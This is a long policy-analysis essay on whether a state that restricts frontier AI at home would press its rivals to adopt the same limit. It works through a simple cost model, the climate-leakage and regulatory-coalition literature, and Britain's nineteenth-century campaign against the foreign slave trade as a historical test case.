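# Would a state that restricts frontier AI at home push other states to do the same?

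## The claim and the background needed to test it

Unilateral restraint is a limit that a state places on its own people and firms without waiting for other states to do the same. The usual objection, in debates over artificial intelligence (AI) as elsewhere, is that rivals carry on and collect the gains. Some people argue that those gains give a state that limits its most advanced AI a reason to make its rivals accept the limit too, so a rule that began in one state may eventually bind the others.

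*Pause For Thought*, a survey of the pause debate on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a proposal close to this. A national regulator would readily approve small AI systems and monitor the most advanced models for signs of danger. Development would stop only until the regulator was operating. Hostile measures, such as cutting AI chip exports, would apply only to countries that neither cooperated with the regulator nor set up their own.

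### What a state would be limiting

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building stronger ones. Developers train these models by running vast amounts of data through a neural network on large numbers of specialised chips, at great expense. Most proposals for limits stem from the worry that this work will lead to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, which its makers might be unable to control.

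A domestic limit could take several forms, and they differ a good deal in what they would cost the state that adopts them.

A ban forbids some kind of development outright. Transformer's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* calls for a prohibition on superintelligence for the foreseeable future, with Britain leading the effort. A pause stops work for a fixed time or until some condition is met. In *mitigating pause failures*, the campaign group PauseAI asks for a pause until developers can prove that AI can be built safely. A licence lets development continue but requires permission for each new step. Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity, compares licensing with the regulation of aviation and medicines. In his proposal, a company would submit a safety case, a documented argument that its next model is safe,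 and a neutral body would approve or refuse it.

The remaining form is a cap on the computing power a developer may use to train a model. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a cap slows progress without stopping it, because better data and better algorithms let developers get more from the same chips. Carlsmith quantifies this with a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a leader that had stopped in a little over two years. Unrestrained rivals would therefore catch up with a capped state and pass it fairly soon, and that prospect is what makes the argument about binding rivals persuasive.

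### The chain

The claim is really five claims, each of which has to hold for the next to matter.

1. A state limits frontier AI at home, alone. This link fails if no state with a serious AI industry adopts such a limit, or if limits arrive only as part of a joint deal.
2. Someone in that state wants rivals bound. The state, or a group within it, becomes a self-interested enforcer: it presses rivals to accept the limit because their freedom costs it something. It would count against this link if the firms that bear the cost lobbied for repeal instead, meaning an end to the domestic limit, or if the state kept its limit and took no interest in what others did.
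3. The state has tools to press them. These might include export controls, treaties, payments, access to its market and, at the extreme, force. The link fails if rivals can do without whatever the state withholds, or if using the tool would hurt the state more than the rivals' freedom does.
4. Rivals comply. A signature is weak evidence here. If a rival signs and does not enforce, or if the activity simply moves to places without the restriction (leakage), the link has failed. It also fails, as a matter of cause and effect, if the rival stops for reasons of its own that the pressure did nothing to create.
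5. The limit becomes a general norm. States that nobody pressed adopt it, and it survives once the pressure ends. Scholars of norms call the stage at which states join mainly because others have joined a norm cascade. A relapse when the pressure lifts would count against this link, and so would the continued absence of a critical state, one without which the norm cannot achieve its purpose.

Every step in this chain can be plausible even if the final result is unlikely. For illustration, if each step had a 70 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones had held, the whole chain would hold about one time in six.

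The first link is in some doubt, because many people who want frontier AI slowed do not want their own country to act alone. PauseAI concedes that if one country pauses, the others will continue. Semafor reports that the AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, advocates a temporary pause by the United States and China together. In the satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter keeps saying he wants to negotiate a mutual pause, but his opponent keeps responding as if he had proposed a unilateral one. A national limit that took effect only after rivals had agreed to match it would not test the claim.

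### Three motives for binding a rival

People can want a rival bound for quite different reasons, and only one of those reasons comes from the domestic limit itself.

A moral motive is the wish to see an activity stopped because it is wrong, whoever gains or loses. Carlsmith describes an actor who drops out of the AI race because it finds destroying humanity with its own hands unacceptable, even if someone else will do so anyway. A government that thought this way would object to a reckless training run in a rival's data centre for the same reason it would object to one at home.

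An actor has a competitive motive when it wants its rivals restricted so that they don't profit from its own restraint. An American AI company under a training cap would have this motive if it asked Washington to deny chips to Chinese developers to keep them from taking its customers.

The safety motive is a state's wish to stop an activity everywhere because it endangers the state wherever it happens. In his paper, Finke imagines the NATO states and China agreeing on a training cap. He expects them to press other states to sign because he thinks AI development puts all of humanity at risk, not only the countries that carry it out.

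This distinction affects what can count as evidence. A state can have the moral or the safety motive without having restrained itself. The AI writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, for example, recommended in 2024 that the United States race ahead and then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, criticise that plan as unclear and dangerous, but it is an example of how a state could press its rivals without first limiting itself. Only the competitive motive results from the restraint, so a restrained state that presses others on grounds of safety might have done so anyway.

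It is also the least dependable of the three, because repealing the domestic limit satisfies it just as well as a foreign limit does, and usually faster. In current AI politics, it mostly works against having a limit at all. Rendall and colleagues note that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, cite the danger of losing ground to competitors. *The Perils of Pausing AI*, an opinion article in the Washington Free Beacon, calls restraint by one side "unilateral disarmament" and objects that it would let other countries overtake America's leading companies. Neither argument leads to a campaign to bind China.

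### Why the slave trade serves as a test

No leading AI power is yet known to have restricted itself and then tried to get others to do the same, so the claim has to be tested on other cases. The fullest is Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade, which carried captive Africans to plantations in the Americas. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) reports that British ships carried 52 per cent of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805, and that British colonies produced 55 per cent of the world's sugar in 1805–06. Both shares were still rising when Parliament abolished the British trade. Britain then spent some sixty years using treaties, payments and force to end the slave trades of other states, a policy that may be called suppression diplomacy. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that it cost nearly 2 per cent of national income a year.

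| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1807 | Parliament abolishes the British slave trade. |
| 1833 | Parliament passes an act to free the slaves in Britain's West Indian colonies; full freedom follows in 1838. |
| 1845 | Parliament authorises the Royal Navy to search Brazilian ships without Brazil's consent. |
| 1850 | British warships enter Brazilian harbours and burn slave ships; Brazil starts to enforce its own ban on imports. |
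| 1867 | Cuba, then a Spanish colony, bans further slave imports, and the Atlantic trade ends. |

British abolitionists expected other nations to quickly follow Britain's 1807 ban on the slave trade, but they did not. Most slave-trading states agreed in principle to stop, several within about ten years, but slavers switched flags and still carried an average of 525,000 people across the Atlantic in each decade from 1811 to 1850. Kaufmann and Pape date the escalation of Britain's efforts to end the foreign trade from about 1835, nearly thirty years after its own ban and just after Parliament had dealt with slavery in Britain's colonies.

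Other states in the same period behaved differently from Britain after similar decisions. The United States banned slave imports in 1808 and kept the ban, but for decades it did almost nothing to stop foreign slavers from using its flag. France abolished both the trade and slavery in the 1790s and restored both in 1802. Restricting itself is therefore not enough to make a state press its rivals to do the same, and any explanation of why Britain did so has to include other causes.

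Kaufmann and Pape chose Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade because it was the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. They call an international action moral if it advances a principle rather than a selfish interest, and costly if it also leaves the acting state's citizens worse off on balance. They consider the competitive explanation, which they call exporting the costs of moral action, and doubt that it accounts for what British governments did. Such an extreme case suits their purpose. It can show that a state may turn its domestic limit into a general norm, and by what steps, but not how often this happens.

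### Where the two cases differ

The slave trade and frontier AI both involve a leading power, a profitable activity that could move elsewhere, and rivals eager to take it up. The largest difference is who gets hurt. The victims of the slave trade were third parties. A Brazilian slave ship did terrible harm to the people in its hold but none to a family in Manchester, so safety was not a motive for British policy. Uncontrolled AI might harm everyone, whether or not their own state had restricted it.

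This could make rivals easier to persuade than Brazil's planters, who stood to lose by stopping whatever Britain did. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence would harm the racers themselves so much that controlling its development is sound strategy even for states that care only about their own power. Carlsmith gives an invented example. Suppose the risk of human extinction is 50 per cent if one's own country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if the rival does, and 10 per cent if both go slowly. If the rival is racing, there is a strong case for racing too. If the rival holds back, racing alone raises the risk by 40 percentage points, and even a purely selfish government can easily be better off holding back too. But a government will only reason this way if it believes figures like these. A government that thinks the danger is imaginary will race whatever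 others do, and Rendall and colleagues find that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would share its makers' aims.

Shared danger also raises the standard a norm has to meet. Closing one branch of the slave trade was a gain even while others stayed open. Rendall and colleagues warn that with AI, the least cautious developer may determine the outcome for everybody, so a norm could fail completely if a single capable state stayed outside it.

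The balance of power is also less favourable than it was for Britain. By the late 1830s the main slave importers left were Cuba and Brazil, both weak beside Britain. When the United States objected to British searches in 1841 and again in 1858, Britain backed down. The United States and China lead in AI, and both have nuclear weapons. An attempt by either to bind the other would therefore look more like Britain's dealings with the United States than its dealings with Brazil. A state that falls behind in AI may also lose military strength, whereas Britain gave up trade and sugar. That risk gives a state that restricts AI a stronger motive to push its rivals to do the same, but it strengthens the case for repealing the restriction just as much.

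However, a state that restricts frontier AI might have a means of pressuring others that Britain lacked. The most advanced chips depend on very few companies, such as ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would aim export controls on chips and chip-making equipment mainly at states outside the agreement, though a coalition would apply them, not a single state. Large data centres are hard to hide, but research on algorithms is much easier to conceal than a slave ship, and Carlsmith regards it as one of the most serious obstacles to any long international pause.

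Time may matter most. Britain needed forty-three years to get Brazil to enforce a ban on the slave trade, and sixty years passed before the trade to Cuba ended. According to Rendall and colleagues, many forecasters now expect AI to match the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks within a decade, and a few think it already does.

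## When restraint gives a state a reason to bind its rivals

A state that loses by its own restraint can accept the loss, try to bind its rivals to the same limit, or drop the limit. This section uses a small invented model to work out when each choice loses the state the least. The model's numbers are in arbitrary units and are not estimates of anything in AI or the slave trade.

### Tolerate, enforce or repeal

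Let b be the competitive loss that the restrained state suffers while its rivals are unrestrained. If the state tolerates this, it loses b. If it tries to enforce the limit abroad, it spends e on pressure, which works with probability p. Since b remains if the pressure fails, the expected loss is e + (1 − p)b. If the state repeals the limit, it avoids the competitive loss but gives up whatever the limit was for and may also suffer politically. Let r be the total loss from repeal.

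Suppose that e is 2, p is 0.5 and r is 12.

| Competitive loss (b) | Cost of tolerating | Cost of enforcing | Cost of repealing | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 12 | Tolerate |
| 10 | 10 | 7 | 12 | Enforce |
| 30 | 30 | 17 | 12 | Repeal |

A bigger loss therefore strengthens the case for pressure only up to a point. Enforcing beats tolerating when e + (1 − p)b is less than b, which simplifies to b > e/p. It beats repealing when e + (1 − p)b is less than r, or b < (r − e)/(1 − p). With these numbers, the state enforces when b is between 4 and 20. Below 4, the burden of a campaign exceeds the loss it can be expected to prevent. Above 20, a one-in-two chance of success leaves so much expected loss that the state does better by repealing the limit.

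The band can also be empty. Its two ends meet when e equals p times r, so pressure is the best choice at some level of loss only if e is less than p times r. Against a rival strong enough to cut p to 0.1, the state in the example would never use pressure. It would tolerate losses up to 12 and repeal its restrictions above that level.

Moral commitment raises r, because voters who think the activity is wrong will punish a government heavily for allowing it again. If r rises from 12 to 24, the top of the band moves from 20 to 44 while the bottom stays at 4, so a state losing 30 presses its rivals instead of repealing. This can happen even if voters have no wish to change what foreigners do, because their opposition makes repeal a harder way to deal with a competitive loss than pressing rivals.

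### Where the competitive loss comes from

Much of b comes from leakage, which economists have studied most closely in climate policy. Schwerhoff, Kornek and colleagues, in *Leadership in Climate Change Mitigation*, distinguish three channels through which one country's emissions cuts can raise emissions elsewhere. Factories may relocate to countries with laxer rules. When the restrained country buys less fuel, the price falls and others burn more. Other governments may also do less because that country is doing more.

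The first two have fairly close parallels in AI, because laboratories and researchers could move abroad, and chips that restrained companies stopped buying would be cheaper for their rivals. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports a warning from OpenAI that "regulatory arbitrage" would drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. The paper criticizes this line of argument and calls the supposed "wild west" of Chinese AI development largely a myth. If China already regulates its developers, a company that moved there would escape less regulation than OpenAI's warning implies.

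How much work leaks abroad depends on whether other countries can take it up. In the relocation model that Schwerhoff and colleagues use, no production moves if other countries cannot expand their output, and less moves if the restrained country already had most of the industry. A state that capped its own AI developers and kept advanced chips from its rivals would be using both effects. But this would reduce b without getting any rival to accept the limit. The restrained state may find that holding rivals back is enough, in which case its restraint would not lead to a general norm.

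The loss also changes with time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a scenario in which a leading AI power halts while a follower six months behind keeps going. The follower needs 12 months to draw level, twice its original lag, because it initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader, and that source runs out as the gap closes. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months. These figures are not measurements, but if they are even roughly right, a state that paused would lose little in the first months and a great deal soon afterwards. In the model, b would rise from the range where the state tolerates its loss into the range where it enforces, and then above that range. Pressure would have to work while b was in the enforcement range, which might last only months.

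The severity of the limit also matters. Gan finds that a leader keeps its lead if it advances at least as fast as the follower could through the follower's own research alone. In his scenario, that takes less than 1 per cent of the leader's computing power, compared with 50 per cent in an all-out race. At half a per cent, the follower can overtake after about 20 months. A state might therefore be able to accept the loss from a drastic slowdown but not from a complete stop, although even a slowdown that preserves the lead shortens the time the leader could later halt without being overtaken.

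### Adding a danger that repeal does not remove

So far the rivals' activity has cost the restrained state only money and position. Suppose it also creates a danger, d, which the state bears whether or not it has a limit of its own. Tolerating now costs b + d. Enforcing costs e + (1 − p)(b + d), since success removes both the loss and the danger. Repealing costs r + d, because dropping a domestic limit does nothing to make a foreign data centre safer. Enforcement beats repeal when

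e + (1 − p)b < r + pd.

If we add a danger of 20 to the case in which b was 30 and the state repealed, the state loses 50 by tolerating, 27 by enforcing and 32 by repealing, so it presses its rivals. The left side of the inequality is still 17, but the right side has risen from 12 to 22.

The danger d may be very large for AI, but that is weak support for the claim that restraint spreads, because the safety motive does not depend on restraint. A state with no limit of its own bears 20 if it does nothing and an expected 12 if it presses its rivals, so it will press them too. In general, the danger alone justifies pressure whenever pd is greater than e. Restraint makes the difference only when the danger is too small to justify a campaign by itself and the competitive loss adds enough to justify one. With a danger of 3 and a competitive loss of 5, an unrestrained state would leave its rivals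 alone, because it would bear 3 by doing nothing and an expected 3.5 by pressing them. A restrained state would press them, because it would bear an expected 6 by doing so, compared with 8 if it tolerated its rivals' conduct and 15 if it repealed its own limit.

A fourth option is to repeal the limit and press the rivals anyway. At b = 30 and d = 20, the state's loss is then r + e + (1 − p)d, or 24, compared with 27 if it presses them while keeping the limit. This is roughly the policy Aschenbrenner recommended to the United States. The calculation assumes that rivals would be just as likely to comply if the state were itself doing what it told them not to do. If their chance of complying fell below 35 per cent, the state would do better to keep its limit. So where the danger is large, restraint adds little to a state's motive for pressing its rivals. If restraint contributes, it does so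 mainly by making them more likely to comply.

Treating d as fixed is a simplification, since the leader's own choices affect it. In Gan's scenario, the probability of a global catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race, 29 per cent if the leader alone pauses for 12 months and 27 per cent if both do. The leader can therefore get nearly all the benefit of a one-year pause by acting alone, and needs its rival to join only if it wants to stop for longer. This result depends on the assumption that the first country to finish somehow ends the danger from the other's programme as well. Gan also finds that some domestic rules, including a monthly ceiling on risk, make the leader's own programme safer but raise the risk to the world, because they slow the leader late in development, when the follower can catch up at a high level of capability. A badly designed limit could therefore increase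 the danger from abroad.

If rivals share the fear, much depends on how strong it is. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, analyse two companies that can each race or slow down while safety research advances at its own pace. If either gets too far ahead of safety, both face a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The companies race when the risk is low and restrain themselves out of self-interest when it is high. At levels of risk in between, either outcome can sustain itself. The companies in the model care only about profit, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

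Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states of unequal strength. The case they call Subversion fits a restrained state with an unrestrained rival. The leader fears catastrophe enough to pause even if the laggard continues, while the laggard fears it less and sees a chance to overtake. The leader then has an obvious reason to pressure the laggard. In the case they call Trust, both states prefer a joint pause to a joint race, and each holds back from pausing only because it suspects the other. A leader that tried to coerce such a rival might deepen the suspicion that prevents a joint pause.

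### Whether going first makes rivals easier to bind

Economists studying pollution have argued for decades about how a unilateral limit affects p. Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*, studied a country that cuts a shared pollutant by more than its own interest requires. Brandt (2003) explains in *Unilateral actions* that each country in the model reduces emissions until the next unit of reduction would cost it more than it gains. When one country makes extra cuts, the environment improves, so further improvement is worth less to the other countries and they reduce their emissions by less. Total emissions still fall, but by less than the first country's extra cuts.

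Sturm and Weimann (2004), in *Unilateral Emissions Abatement*, give a numerical example with five countries. When the leader raises its emissions reduction from 30 units to 40, each of the other four lowers its own from 47 to 46, so the total reduction rises by six units.

The outcome can be worse if negotiations follow. According to Sturm and Weimann, Hoel shows that an earlier unilateral cut weakens the leading country's bargaining position, and that the total reduction after the talks is smaller than if it had waited. Suppose that a pause sets back the country that makes it by 10 and benefits the other by 15. If two countries agree to pause together, each gains 5. But if one has already paused permanently, the other has its 15 and would only lose 10 by pausing too, so it has no reason to agree. Konrad and Thum (2014), in *Climate Policy Negotiations with Incomplete Information*, similarly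 find that when countries are unsure of each other's costs, a unilateral commitment to large cuts leaves less to gain from a global agreement and so makes one less likely.

The state that went first could threaten to resume, but the threat is believable only if resuming would be easy for it, which means a low r. A morally committed state is more willing to press others because it can't escape its competitive loss through repeal, but those others also know that it will keep its limit whatever they do. Its government therefore has to offer or threaten something other than its own restraint, such as payments or trade sanctions, which raises e.

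It is doubtful how far this applies to AI, because the emissions model assumes that each country's effort makes the others' efforts less valuable. If the least cautious developer determines the danger, each country's restraint may instead make the others' restraint more valuable. A rival that accepted risk figures like Carlsmith's would become more willing to stop once the leader had stopped, but one that did not would benefit from the leader's restraint and keep developing AI, much as countries do with emissions in Hoel's model.

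Several economists have replied that a country that goes first can change what others believe. Schwerhoff (2016), in *The economics of leadership in climate change mitigation*, lists three reasons others might follow: a sense of fairness, information that the leader's action reveals, and lower costs once the leader has done the early work. Brandt develops the second reason. If one country privately discovers that cutting emissions is cheap, and costs are similar elsewhere, it can prove this by cutting more than a country with high costs would. Saying so would not be enough, because every country wants its neighbours to believe cutting is cheap.

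The AI version would concern danger more than cost. A government with access to the most advanced laboratories may know things about the risks that others do not, and stopping a lucrative programme would be a much stronger sign of alarm than a speech. The loss b therefore has some value as evidence, because rivals would learn very little from a limit that involved no loss.

Brandt also warns that the country most likely to move first is the one with the highest hopes for how others will respond, so it is also likely to be disappointed. He compares this to the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction tends to have overestimated what the item is worth. British abolitionists in 1807, who expected other nations to follow quickly, fit this pattern well.

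Urpelainen (2011) argues in *Can Unilateral Leadership Promote International Environmental Cooperation?* that a politician who cares about the environment and expects to lose office soon may act alone to make future cuts cheaper, so that a less interested successor has less reason to refuse them. An early AI limit could do something similar if it left behind trained inspectors and tested audit methods. These would make the state a more dependable party to a later agreement, but they might not lead it to press other states to accept limits.

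The evidence on whether others follow is mixed. Sturm and Weimann tested leadership in a laboratory with 120 economics students, who played ten rounds in groups of five. In half the groups, one student chose first and the others saw that choice before making their own. These leaders mostly began close to the level that would have been best for the whole group, but few of the others responded in kind, and most exploited the leader. The students could not reward or punish each other, so the experiment tested the effect of example without pressure.

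*Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, a study of public attitudes to climate pledges, offers more support for going first. It found that only unconditional pledges raised public support for ambitious policy in foreign countries, while promises to act if others did had no such effect. This is in tension with the bargaining argument, which favours holding back one's own restraint as something to trade. The two may well apply to different audiences, since a foreign public may admire an unconditional limit that a foreign negotiator would accept without offering anything in return.

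Schwerhoff and colleagues weigh leakage and free-riding against six ways a leader may encourage others. They conclude that the encouraging effects may well be larger, but grant that most are hard to quantify. They expect a leader to do best if it is good at producing useful knowledge, has credibility abroad and has an economy similar to those of the main polluters. *Will leading by example help in mitigating climate change?*, a comment on Schwerhoff's article, disputes the mechanisms and puts more weight on free-riding and leakage. On this evidence, a state that limits AI should not expect its example to be the main reason others follow, and it is plausible but unproven that p is higher after restraint than before it.

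### Who does the pressing

Within a state, some groups bear the competitive loss from a limit and others care about its purpose, so no single decision-maker adds up the losses as in the model. The state becomes likely to pressure its rivals when both kinds of group want it to.

The economics of the first group goes back to *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983). A dominant company can profit from a measure that increases its own costs if the measure raises the market price by more. Suppose a new product standard costs the dominant company £1 per unit and its smaller rivals £5. The rivals produce less, the price rises by £3, and the dominant company earns £2 more on every unit it sells. Unlike a price war, this requires no period of losses and works even if the rivals stay in business, usually at consumers' expense.

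A company already under a domestic limit stands to gain even more from extending it to foreign competitors, because it is already paying to comply. If making them comply raises prices, the increase is profit for the company. It has this competitive motive whether or not it believes in the rule's purpose.

Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains why such companies seldom campaign alone. The title refers to laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they shut down legal competition for a day. The moral group supplies a public reason for the law, and the commercial group has money at stake. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle notes that scholars have since used the idea to explain subjects as different as antitrust and the North American Free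 Trade Agreement. A theory this flexible is easy to fit to events afterwards, so it helps to look for cases where the order of events can test it.

DeSombre (1995), in *Baptists and Bootleggers for the Environment*, examined 13 American laws that used or threatened import restrictions to make other countries adopt conservation measures. Industry and environmentalists had sometimes fought over the original domestic standard. Once it put American companies at a disadvantage against foreign competitors who did not have to meet it, the former opponents joined forces to extend it to other countries. DeSombre argues that the laws were more than a scheme by industry to protect itself from foreign competition. In a later book, she asked which American rules on endangered species, air pollution and fisheries the United States tried to spread, and found that power and threats did much to get other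 countries to adopt them.

These cases are the best evidence in this literature that a domestic limit can give the companies it restricts a self-interested reason to want it enforced on foreign rivals. They also show that those companies may settle for less than a general norm. The companies wanted foreign competitors either to meet the standard or to lose access to the American market, and shutting competitors out would have satisfied them without saving any animals abroad. An AI company under a cap might similarly settle for a ban on foreign models at home, which would protect its domestic sales but do nothing about a dangerous training run in another country. Because the cases include only laws that passed, they can't show how often restrained industries sought repeal instead.

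In AI the commercial partner has been hard to identify. Yandle, writing in Reason, applied his theory to the OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, who had called for a licensing system and whose warnings about the survival of humanity supplied the moral appeal. But a domestic licence would mainly burden smaller domestic competitors, so asking for one is different from asking for limits on foreign rivals. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) studied how large AI companies influence their regulators and found that the most frequent justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. Companies that make these arguments before a limit exists might change their position once they could not remove it, as DeSombre's industries did, but they would probably push for its repeal first.

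The alliance also weakens over time. Yandle points out that regulated companies may turn against rules they once valued when technology or prices change. A restrained industry can also shrink until it has little left to defend. Suppose an industry earning 100 a year loses a fifth of its remaining business to foreign rivals every year, and lost customers never return. Suppose also that a successful campaign to bind the rivals would cost 10 and be worth a fifth of whatever the industry still earns. At the start, the campaign would bring 20, so it is worth the cost. After four years, the industry earns 41 and the campaign would bring only about 8, so nobody has a commercial reason to pay for it. By then, companies that moved abroad to escape the limit will oppose the campaign, since they profit from the absence of a rule in their new home.

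How fast this happens depends on the kind of limit. A standard leaves companies in business and competing with foreign rivals, as the American anti-bribery law of 1977 left exporters, so there are still companies that feel the loss. A ban ends the business it targets, so any lasting commercial pressure has to come from a related trade. After a ban on training frontier models, that pressure might come from companies still selling older models against newer foreign ones. After Britain banned the slave trade in 1807, its slave traders had no lawful trade left to protect, but West Indian planters still had to compete with sugar growers in Cuba and Brazil who could keep importing slaves.

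## Who in Britain wanted the foreign slave trade stopped, and why

West Indian planters had an obvious competitive motive to want the foreign slave trade stopped. If those who lose from their own state's restraint push to have it enforced on other states, we would expect the planters to have driven Britain's suppression diplomacy. Whether they did depends on how much influence they had and on how much of Britain's loss a campaign against foreign slavers could have recovered.

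### The cost of restraint and the cost of enforcement

Kaufmann and Pape count a policy as costly moral action only if the government justifies it on moral grounds and many citizens realise that it costs them something. Its strongest supporters must also bear some of the cost. Kaufmann and Pape say a small group has hijacked the state if it makes everyone else bear the cost, or even profits from the policy. A campaign that Britain ran to benefit its planters would therefore not qualify.

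By their count, about 5,000 Britons died suppressing the slave trade, most of them from disease. The West Africa Squadron, the naval force that patrolled the African coast for slave ships from 1819, suffered the worst losses. They also estimate Britain's average yearly financial loss from 1808 to 1867.

| Source of loss | Per cent of national income |
|---|---|
| Diplomacy, courts and navy | 0.05 |
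| Compensation to slave owners at emancipation | 0.09 |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 |
| The slave trade, including supplies to slave traders | 0.55 |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Lower exports to Britain's West Indian colonies | 0.54 |
| Lost business in shipping sugar | 0.23 |
| Dearer sugar for consumers in Britain | 0.24 |
| Published total | 1.78 |

The rows add up to 1.95. The difference between this and Kaufmann and Pape's total equals the entry for West African exports, so they may have left that entry out.

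Only the first row, about a thirty-sixth of the published total, is the cost of enforcement, meaning what Britain spent on stopping other nations' slavers. Nearly all the rest is the cost of restraint, which Britain would have borne even if the Royal Navy had never boarded a foreign ship. The historian Alan Lester makes this point against campaigners for a memorial to the squadron, who had presented the whole total as the squadron's cost.

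The division is not exact, because a campaign that deprived Cuba and Brazil of labour would also have raised the price of sugar in Britain. The larger figures are also much less certain than the one in the first row, because they depend on what Britain would have earned if it had gone on trading in slaves, and supplying them to its colonies, for another sixty years.

Although enforcement cost little by this measure, it used a noticeable part of the navy. Burroughs (2015), in *Suppression of the Atlantic slave trade*, writes that the squadron peaked in the mid- to late 1840s at more than 36 vessels and 4,000 personnel. That was roughly 15 per cent of the warships in commission and a tenth of the navy's workforce. The economic historian David Eltis, whom Lester quotes, found that the squadron shrank when the navy needed ships for the Opium War and later the Crimean War.

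Britain's competitive loss was large and the cost of pressing its rivals was small, so by the earlier model enforcement should have been attractive even if it was unlikely to succeed. But in that model, successful pressure removes the whole competitive loss, and in Britain's case it would not have. Even if every other nation had given up the slave trade, British merchants would still have forgone the 0.55 per cent of national income that they could have made from it, and the Treasury would not have recovered the compensation it paid to slave owners.

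British colonies might have won back sugar customers, which would have revived some exports to the West Indies and some of the carrying trade. Those two rows come to 0.77 per cent, so the gain could hardly have been larger, and British consumers would have paid for part of it through higher sugar prices. Some advocates of suppression also expected Africa to buy more British goods of other kinds, but Kaufmann and Pape find that this did not happen. A competitive loss is a reason to press rivals only if their compliance would recover it. Much of what Britain had lost would not have come back this way, and the main exception was the sugar planters' business.

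The planters had reason to complain. In the 35 years after abolition, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly 25 per cent, while production in competing slave economies rose by more than 210 per cent. Britain's share of the world's sugar fell from 55 per cent in 1805 to 15 per cent by 1850. Most of that fall was due to rivals' growth. If all other producers had grown by 210 per cent and British colonial production had stayed the same, Britain's share would have fallen to about 28 per cent.

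### The planters as enforcers

The planters, and the merchants and shippers who depended on them, were known at the time as the West India interest, and they fought abolition for two decades. After losing, they supported aggressive action against foreign slave trades. Kaufmann and Pape accept that they did so to deny labour to their competitors. DeSombre found much the same change among American industries that had opposed conservation rules until the rules bound them.

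Repealing the abolition act would have suited the planters better, since it would have given them new slaves as well as parity with Cuba. But repeal soon became politically hopeless. In the Yorkshire election of 1807, opponents accused Henry Lascelles of favouring the slave trade. *Slavery, Abolition & Black Voters*, from ECPPEC, a research project on English elections, quotes his committee's reply, a handbill assuring voters that he would oppose any attempt to repeal the act. This did not satisfy the abolitionists, who told voters to choose Lord Milton and William Wilberforce, the movement's leader in Parliament. If even a candidate suspected of favouring the trade did not think supporting repeal would win votes, few others can have thought so.

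So the planters did want their rivals bound, much as the claim about restraint predicts, but they lacked the power to bring it about. Kaufmann and Pape collect estimates of their committed supporters in the House of Commons, which had 658 members: between 20 and 36 in 1796–1807, between 35 and 56 in the mid-1820s, and only 12 to 19 in 1833. Britain put more pressure on other states after the planters' support in Parliament had fallen. The squadron averaged fewer than ten ships before 1835, about 15 from then until 1843, and about 30 from 1844 to the early 1850s.

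These figures don't count people who helped the planters for their own reasons. In 1833 Parliament granted slave owners £20 million in compensation. Kaufmann and Pape attribute this largely to upper-class members who did not want to set a precedent against private property. A tariff also protected West Indian sugar until 1846. The planters depended on allies to get more than their numbers would suggest.

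Most of those allies had no economic reason to help them against Cuba and Brazil. By the late 1830s, a further cut in the supply of slave labour would have made tropical goods more expensive for nearly everyone in Britain. It would also have weakened Cuba and Brazil relative to Britain, but Kaufmann and Pape find little evidence that ministers cared about gains over such weak states.

In a review that The Victorian Web's *The Anti-Slavery Campaign* quotes, the historian Howard Temperley argues that a British government concerned only with national advantage would have done better to return to slave trading. He writes that Britain could have dominated the slave trade and outproduced Cuba and Brazil. Britain kept refusing to do this, so something other than competition was keeping its ban on its own slave trade in place.

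Ministers sometimes used competitive arguments, but these are poor evidence of a competitive motive. In May 1806 Parliament banned the slave trade to French colonies that Britain had captured. Ministers argued that the ban served the national interest, because the colonies would probably go back to France after the war and Britain had no reason to strengthen them first. Kaufmann and Pape call this a thin pretence that fooled nobody. When an opponent accused the prime minister, Lord Grenville, of disguising abolition in this way, he answered that he would be "glad indeed, not of the disguise, but of the abolition". Critics of Britain usually suspected the opposite, that its moral language hid a selfish policy.

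### Williams and his critics

According to Stamatov's summary in *Beyond and against capitalism* (2014), the Trinidadian historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that colonial slavery had become unprofitable for British capitalists by the time Parliament abolished it in the 1830s. If he was right, Britain gave up very little by abolishing slavery, and its later campaign would be a poor guide to how states behave after giving up something valuable.

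Roger Anstey, Seymour Drescher and David Eltis answered him in the 1970s and 1980s with evidence on trade and profits. Investors in slaving voyages normally earned a little under 10 per cent. Sugar production reached a record 310,000 tons in 1805, and the British West Indies' share of Britain's overseas trade peaked at 21 per cent in 1803–07, just as Parliament was ending the slave trade. Drescher called his book *Econocide* because he thought Britain had destroyed a thriving part of its economy. On this evidence, the decline came after abolition and largely because of it. Kaufmann and Pape say the theory that slavery was already in decline has been discredited, and Stamatov agrees that economic rationality cannot explain abolition.

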